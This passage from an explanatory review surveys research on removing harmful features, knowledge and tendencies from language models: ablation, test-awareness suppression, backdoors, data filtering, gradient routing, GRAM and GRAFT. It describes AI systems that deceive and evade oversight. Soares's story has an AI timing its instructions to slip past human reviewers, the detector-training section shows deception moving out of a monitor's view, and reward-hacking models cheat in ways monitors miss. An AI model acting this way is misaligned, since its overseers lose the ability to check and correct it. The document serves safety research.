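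| Later layers learn to get around the penalty | Freeze every layer after layer 20 | Misalignment still returns |
| Other features take over at or before layer 20 | Put the original model's layer-20 activation back at each generated token | Misalignment disappears |

They also repeated the search for harmful features on the model that had relapsed, and found new features in layer 20 that could steer it towards misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it. This is the clearest evidence so far on the last of the original proposal's five conditions, that no other part of the network takes over the same job.

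### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Anthropic has also used removal to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. This question arose in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found low rates of deception in the model, but according to Fortune (2025) it could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model recognised the tests.

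Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments on suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, both in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving and in longer automated audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the researchers steered against dictionary features of this kind, and against directions they had built by contrasting sentences that describe a scenario as fiction with sentences that describe it as real.

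The steering made Claude much less likely to say that it was being tested. In some cases it also made the model misbehave more often.

The obvious interpretation is that some of Claude's good behaviour depended on its belief that it was in a test, which would be worrying because users don't usually send it tests. Another possibility is that the features also helped Claude behave well in other ways. A feature for suspicious content probably helps a model notice attempts to manipulate it, and one for AI safety may help it recognise blackmail as wrong. Suppressing either could cause misbehaviour even in a model that would have behaved just as well outside a test. This problem is smaller for directions built from contrasting sentences, though even "this is real" and "this is fiction" differ in more than whether someone is testing the model.

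If removing these features makes a model behave worse, developers would not want to ship it that way. The experiment is more useful for diagnosis, because it can reveal behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Anthropic has repeated it on another model. The question had become more pressing by 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

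### Trying to switch off backdoors

A backdoor is harder to remove because the unwanted behaviour stays hidden until its trigger appears. Someone who downloads an abliterated model cannot easily tell whether its uploader also added a backdoor.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They did not assume that the user knew the trigger. They built their steering direction from six simple questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work to build probes for backdoored models. Anthropic had found that such probes could detect when the models were misbehaving.

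Pushing the model in the chosen direction worked no better against the backdoor than pushing it in random directions. This comparison matters because a large push in any direction can disturb a backdoor, along with everything else the model does. In these tests, no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

A direction can be good for detecting a behaviour but useless for preventing it. If a backdoor makes a model both write malicious code and represent its situation as unusual, a probe can detect the second effect. Pushing that representation back to normal would stop the probe from detecting the backdoor, but the model would still write malicious code. A direction built from the trigger worked better, presumably because it is closer to the cause, but a user who knew the trigger could avoid the trigger anyway.

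That leaves the problem of finding the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. The researchers trained steering vectors to produce the action without the trigger, then compared the vectors with dictionary features to interpret them. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A 2026 benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, tested a wider range of methods and found similar results. Some could detect that a model had probably been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

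Shone and Dunlap's auditor identified a backdoor triggered by the year 2027, but it had the original model for comparison. Without the original model, removing a backdoor by its features currently seems unlikely to work.

### Whether deception has a part that can be cut out

All of these methods assume that an unwanted tendency has some identifiable basis inside the model. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this may stop being true for deception as AI systems become more capable. If a system can pursue its goals better by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about its situation, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too, even if none of its individual steps is deceptive.

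Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it until any thought that leads towards deception shuts down. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but thoughts about human review are among those that shut down. The AI also has no memory of rejected instructions, so it extrapolates from the delays and concludes that a very long message might stall the laboratory for 200 years.

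It tries to work out what causes the delays, but its reasoning keeps stalling. So it translates the situation into an abstract graph with points, weighted connections and a goal, a method that has often helped with other problems. Using the graph, it finds that it should send a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past the reviewers. The mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts isn't triggered, because it has never been used on graphs. Extending it to graphs could damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan network routes.

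Someone with a list of features would struggle to choose which to remove, because every feature in this story is useful. Removing "look at the problem in another way" would prevent the deception but would also cripple the AI. Soares adds that early success at preventing deception would prove little, since a less capable system may only be able to deceive in the obvious ways that developers have trained away.

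Soares admits that the story is fanciful. One weak point is that the graph contains information about how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. To build it, the AI has to represent human review in some form, which its training was supposed to prevent. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center also asked, when commenting on a draft, why the AI's way around the block would be as exotic as a graph rather than something mundane. Soares thought this a fair question. A mundane workaround could be easier to catch, but it would also need less intelligence, so Xu's point doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken Soares's argument.

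The persona experiments address a different part of the argument by showing that a real, broad tendency to misbehave can depend on a few features. At least some bad behaviour therefore has a part that can be removed. But those models misbehaved because training had strengthened a malicious persona, not through reasoning that lying would help achieve a goal. GPT-4o's suggestion to rob a bank was open and a bit silly, which is nearly the opposite of what worries Soares. Removing persona features may therefore work well against deception that comes from a persona but do nothing about deception that comes from such reasoning.

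Xu also said that most people who want non-deceptive AI hope to train it to report its internals faithfully, rather than simply punish deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that this has a similar problem, because an AI can understand its internals perfectly well and not care about reporting them.

Another reply is that AI systems won't have goals that deception would serve. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that models are very unlikely to acquire long-term goals or an understanding of their own situation in pretraining, and that deceptive alignment (behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later) would also need the right properties to develop in a dangerous order. Models have since become good at recognising tests, which is part of understanding their situation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ability grew during the later stages of training, so it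 doesn't contradict Wheaton's claim about pretraining, but the argument now depends more on the claim about goals.

Soares sees two ways to prevent deception. Developers can make sure that deception would not help the AI achieve its goals, or that the AI never combines its abilities in a way that lets it discover that deception would help and act on this. Removing features is an attempt at the second approach, which Soares thinks would take a far deeper understanding of the AI than a list of features provides, and probably also staff who review every clever new combination of ideas as it arises.

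The first way out is partly possible without looking inside the model. In the story, reviewers are less careful on some days than on others. If they checked every long instruction equally well, the AI would gain nothing by timing its message. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a response to Soares, also starts from the point that a system can mislead people without considering how to deceive them. It recommends watching for the specific bad outcome and stopping it as it begins. This seems right for outcomes that developers can describe in advance, but it doesn't help much with ones they haven't thought of.

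### Training against a detector

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a separate objection in 2022. If developers train a model to keep the reading of a bad-thought detector low, training favours models with fewer bad thoughts, but also models whose bad thoughts the detector misses. Soares mentions the same problem and describes the result as an AI that is "illegibly deceptive rather than non-deceptive".

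A small example shows when this happens. Suppose a plan to mislead users has strength a along a direction that the detector reads and strength b along one that it doesn't read. The task rewards the model most when the total strength is 2, and developers add a penalty on the part they can see. The loss is

L = (2 − a − b)² + λa²

If the plan starts with a = 2 and b = 0, training ends with a = 0 and b = 2. The plan is as strong as before, but the detector reads zero. If the task did not reward the plan, only the term λa² would be left, so a would fall to zero and b would stay at zero. In this example, the penalty creates hidden deception only when something else in training keeps rewarding the behaviour.

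Concept ablation fine-tuning uses no penalty, but the underlying problem remains. During training, *a* contributes nothing, so the loss is (2 − *b*)² and *b* still rises to 2. Training therefore rewards finding a substitute for *a*, although it doesn't reward fooling a detector.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer training runs look a lot like this. Their models were trained to give bad advice, so the task kept rewarding something close to the blocked tendency, and other features eventually took over. Training on good data would create much less of this pressure, but some would remain because developers sometimes reward bad behaviour without realising it, for instance when a model fools the person or program that grades its work.

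*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into the problem in 2000 with simulated organisms. To stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms eventually evolved to recognise the test environment and pause reproduction until they were released. Evolution differs from the gradual adjustment of a network's weights, but both favour whatever passes the test.

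This objection is much weaker against a single removal. If developers find the feature, set a to zero and stop there, b doesn't change. They may have missed something, but they haven't taught the model to hide anything. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of them without ever flagging an honest one. Using it once to discard models leaves 800 honest ones and 10 deceptive ones, so the deceptive share falls from 20% to about 1.2%. This is well worth doing, but the detector can't find the last 10, and training all the remaining models against it would give the developers no further evidence about which ones are deceptive.

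A team can easily move from one case to the other by accident. It might remove a feature, continue training, find that the behaviour has returned, remove another feature, and repeat this until its tests look clean. The team is then selecting for a model that passes its tests, even without a penalty in the loss, so each extra round makes a clean result weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone.

The best practical reply to Yudkowsky is to keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result. This is also why Amodei advises against training directly on what interpretability shows. Some evidence suggests that holding detectors out can work. When misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models, it had moved away from the 20 blocked features, but a new search of the same dictionary could still find features that controlled it. That search relied on a clearly misaligned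 model and prompts that brought out its misaligned behaviour. Researchers would have much less evidence to guide a search if a model hid its behaviour as well as its features.

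## Training a model so that knowledge can be deleted later

All the removal methods so far start with a network that has already learned something harmful. Developers can also act earlier, either by keeping dangerous material out of the training text or by making the model store it in a part of the network that they chose in advance and can delete later. Neither approach requires searching the finished network for harmful features.

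### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on worrying topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about nine in ten, go straight into the training data. A small classifier checks the rest and rejects those that look dangerous. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers also tried a version without the classifier, which drops every document with two or more of the terms.

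The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests. The results are in percent, and the last column is for a model whose filter used the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens.

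| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biorisk, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model was fairly weak, so it had less dangerous knowledge to lose than a frontier model would.

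The filtered models' resistance to retraining was the most impressive result. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on the papers behind the WMDP questions. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that their scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. The unlearning method Circuit Breakers held up much less well, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid its protection.

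O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run it for that long can probably run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no defence the researchers tried survived fine-tuning combined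 with an abstract in the prompt.

A developer that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by giving a vaccine laboratory a filtered model plus a database of virology papers, and giving everyone else only the filtered model.

### Filtering single words

Dropping whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and still misses short dangerous passages. For example, GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some French from the few French phrases in them.

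In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. They labelled tokens with the help of sparse autoencoders, then trained a classifier that needs little compute to do the labelling. Feature dictionaries can therefore be useful even before the new model is trained.

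The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering also worked better on larger models. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did, even though they had learned little medicine.

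The main practical drawback of filtering is that it produces one model with a fixed set of knowledge. A developer who wants a second version that includes virology knowledge has to train it separately, which is very expensive for a frontier model.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing avoids the second training run by controlling where a model stores what it learns. Ordinary training changes each weight w in proportion to its gradient g:

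w ← w − ηg

where η is a small step size. In its simplest form, gradient routing adds a mask m:

w ← w − ηmg

The mask depends on both the weight and the text. For a virology paper, m could be 1 for weights in a region set aside for virology and 0 everywhere else. The model still uses all its weights to predict the text, but training on it changes only the weights in the virology region.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They add extra neurons to a model, route the chosen text to them during training, and delete them afterwards. They tested this on a 700-million-parameter model by routing only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deletion raised the model's loss more on general text than on virology text. After brief training on general text to repair the damage and some retraining on two virology documents,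 the loss was 0.18 higher than before deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. So the method had removed something specific to virology, but not much.

They also found an effect they call absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They think that once a region contains useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

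Absorption matters because real labels are never complete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues measured it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They labelled 80% of the Spanish text for routing and left the other 20%, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If they had instead filtered the data and missed the same 20%, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

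Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. After deletion, the routed model needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology. A model trained on data filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science also needed 350, but the routed model kept more knowledge of the last three subjects. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 50. The routed model needed about 5% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge.

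### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the procedure:

1. **Add the modules.** Each MLP layer gets a small extra group of neurons, called a module, for each chosen subject. In the main experiment, each module is a tenth as wide as the ordinary MLP.
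2. **Train on general text.** The general weights learn as usual. On some batches, the researchers also switch on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
3. **Train on a chosen subject.** For a virology paper, the general weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module learns from the paper while the general weights are frozen. The other modules are off.
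4. **Delete or keep each module.** After training, developers switch off the modules for any subject that a given user should not have.

With four subjects, the output of an MLP layer is

E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x)

where E₀ is the ordinary MLP, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. To get all of them by filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models.

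The amount of freezing in step 3 is adjustable. In the main experiments, the general weights were frozen for about half of the batches on the chosen subjects and updated on the rest. More freezing separates the subjects better, but the model learns less from the text overall.

### Three tests of GRAM

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on some text means that the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything else.

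The researchers first tested GRAM on a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. They compared it with filtering and with MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
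| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio of 0.77 should be compared with the 0.78 reached by a model trained on stories with the topics filtered out, rather than with zero, because children's stories share most of their language whatever their topic. GRAM matched filtering almost exactly, while a little retraining reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect.

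The next, more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again removed subjects and kept the model's other knowledge about as well as filtering did, and retraining again undid most of MaxEnt's effect. Several modules also worked well together, although the model had never trained with all of them on.

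Roland and colleagues matched GRAM on the main comparison with a simpler method, in which they trained a model on general text, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once and when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the training text, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The researchers attribute this to absorption but have not confirmed it.

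Finally, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects from each. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and the performance gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. Small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn details specific to a subject, which they lack when that subject is removed. The largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attributed to its training settings. They ran the 2 and 5 billion parameter sizes only once.

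The retraining in the two larger tests used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one 600th of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues intended this to represent an attacker with limited resources, and they expect that more data would bring back some of the knowledge. The results therefore show that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but they don't show that it would resist a large one.

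They also measured only how well the models predict text. A model that predicts virology papers badly is probably bad at answering questions about them, but nobody tested this directly. It is unclear whether the subjects would stay separate within the model after the later training that turns it into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not tested GRAM at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model, and may never do so.

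### Subjects that are hard to separate

GRAM requires developers to choose which subjects to make removable before training, instead of searching for features afterwards. If they overlook a dangerous subject, the model will learn it in its general weights, and switching off a module won't remove it. Absorption helps when some labels are missing, but someone still has to name the subject and label enough examples for absorption to start.

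The knowledge removed can be narrower than a whole subject. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model that stores knowledge in many small parts, called sinks, which can be switched off separately. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the model referred to Hogwarts with the Harry Potter sink on and wrote about a city council with it off. With the sink off, it scored about the same on questions about the books as a model retrained without them. But fictional characters are an easy case, because hardly any other knowledge depends on them.

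Dangerous knowledge is often entangled with useful knowledge. Suppose that making some pathogen more dangerous takes ten pieces of knowledge, and nine of them are in undergraduate textbooks. If the developer put only the tenth in the module, the other nine would stay in the general weights, and a capable model might work out the missing one. If the developer put all ten in the module, the public version would lose much of its knowledge of ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an entangled ability may unavoidably harm the abilities connected to it, and claim only that gradient routing could make this trade-off less severe than filtering does.

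This problem is probably more serious for some subjects than others. Rathi and Radford separated medicine from biology quite cleanly, at least in small models. Hacking may be harder to separate from programming, since people find flaws in software with much the same skills they use to write it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot recently removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, hundreds of times larger than the models in the GRAM study.

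The encouraging trend up to 5 billion parameters may not continue in larger models. Larger models lose more when a subject is missing, but they are also better at working out what is missing from what they still know. At some size, that ability could outweigh the loss.

### Storing a tendency apart

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data works as well for tendencies as for knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to learn it, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be rude or go along with a harmful request. Earlier studies found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

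Filtering may still help a little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models gave fewer misaligned answers when trained on data without discussion of AI. Adding positive examples of AI behaviour helped much more than removing text.

Gradient routing could in principle store a tendency in its own part of the network, and Cloud and colleagues tried this in a toy world. They wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to walk to a diamond rather than a ghost. Only some episodes were supervised, meaning that the training program could distinguish the diamond from the ghost, and the agent could detect which episodes these were. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in supervised episodes and to go to it in the others if it was nearby. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate modules, and using only the diamond module gave good results even when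 few episodes were supervised.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested the idea on reward hacking in language models. The method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a finished model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checks each of the model's attempts at a task for cheating. If it flags an attempt, only the adapter to delete learns from it; otherwise both learn. The researchers also train the model some of the time with only the adapter to keep switched on, so that the model works properly without the other one.

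The monitor never changes the reward. In the earlier example of a plan with a visible strength *a* and a hidden strength *b*, penalising *a* made *b* grow. GRAFT does not penalise *a* during training but deletes it afterwards, so training does not favour cheating in ways the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles where it could also score by cheating. A monitor could detect only one kind of cheating. When they penalised flagged attempts, that kind disappeared, but the model cheated in an undetected way about 26% of the time. With GRAFT, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training, but almost never after they deleted one of its two adapters. Its success rate on the puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of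 the time, so the larger reduction with GRAFT depended on the routing.

They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, and it never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of them, as did the model before training. This suggests that GRAFT can weaken a tendency the model already had, whereas filtering only avoids adding to it. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and the comparison was unclear. The researchers trained only one model per method and note that ignoring a user's instructions is not always desirable.

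Deletion does not always work so well. If a model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from. Deleting the adapter may also remove some useful skills. If the cheating the monitor detects is too different from the cheating it misses, the undetected cheating can remain after deletion. The monitors were simple programs with known blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks where penalties were known to fail.

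Deception would be a harder case than reward hacking. GRAFT needs a monitor that catches at least some of the behaviour, and the monitor would catch fewer examples from a model that deceives people well. The deception it caught would also have to rely on the same features as the deception it missed. That seems plausible if both come from something like a malicious persona. It is much less plausible if the model deceives in the way Soares describes, by combining abilities it also uses for honest work, because those abilities would be in the part of the network that developers keep.
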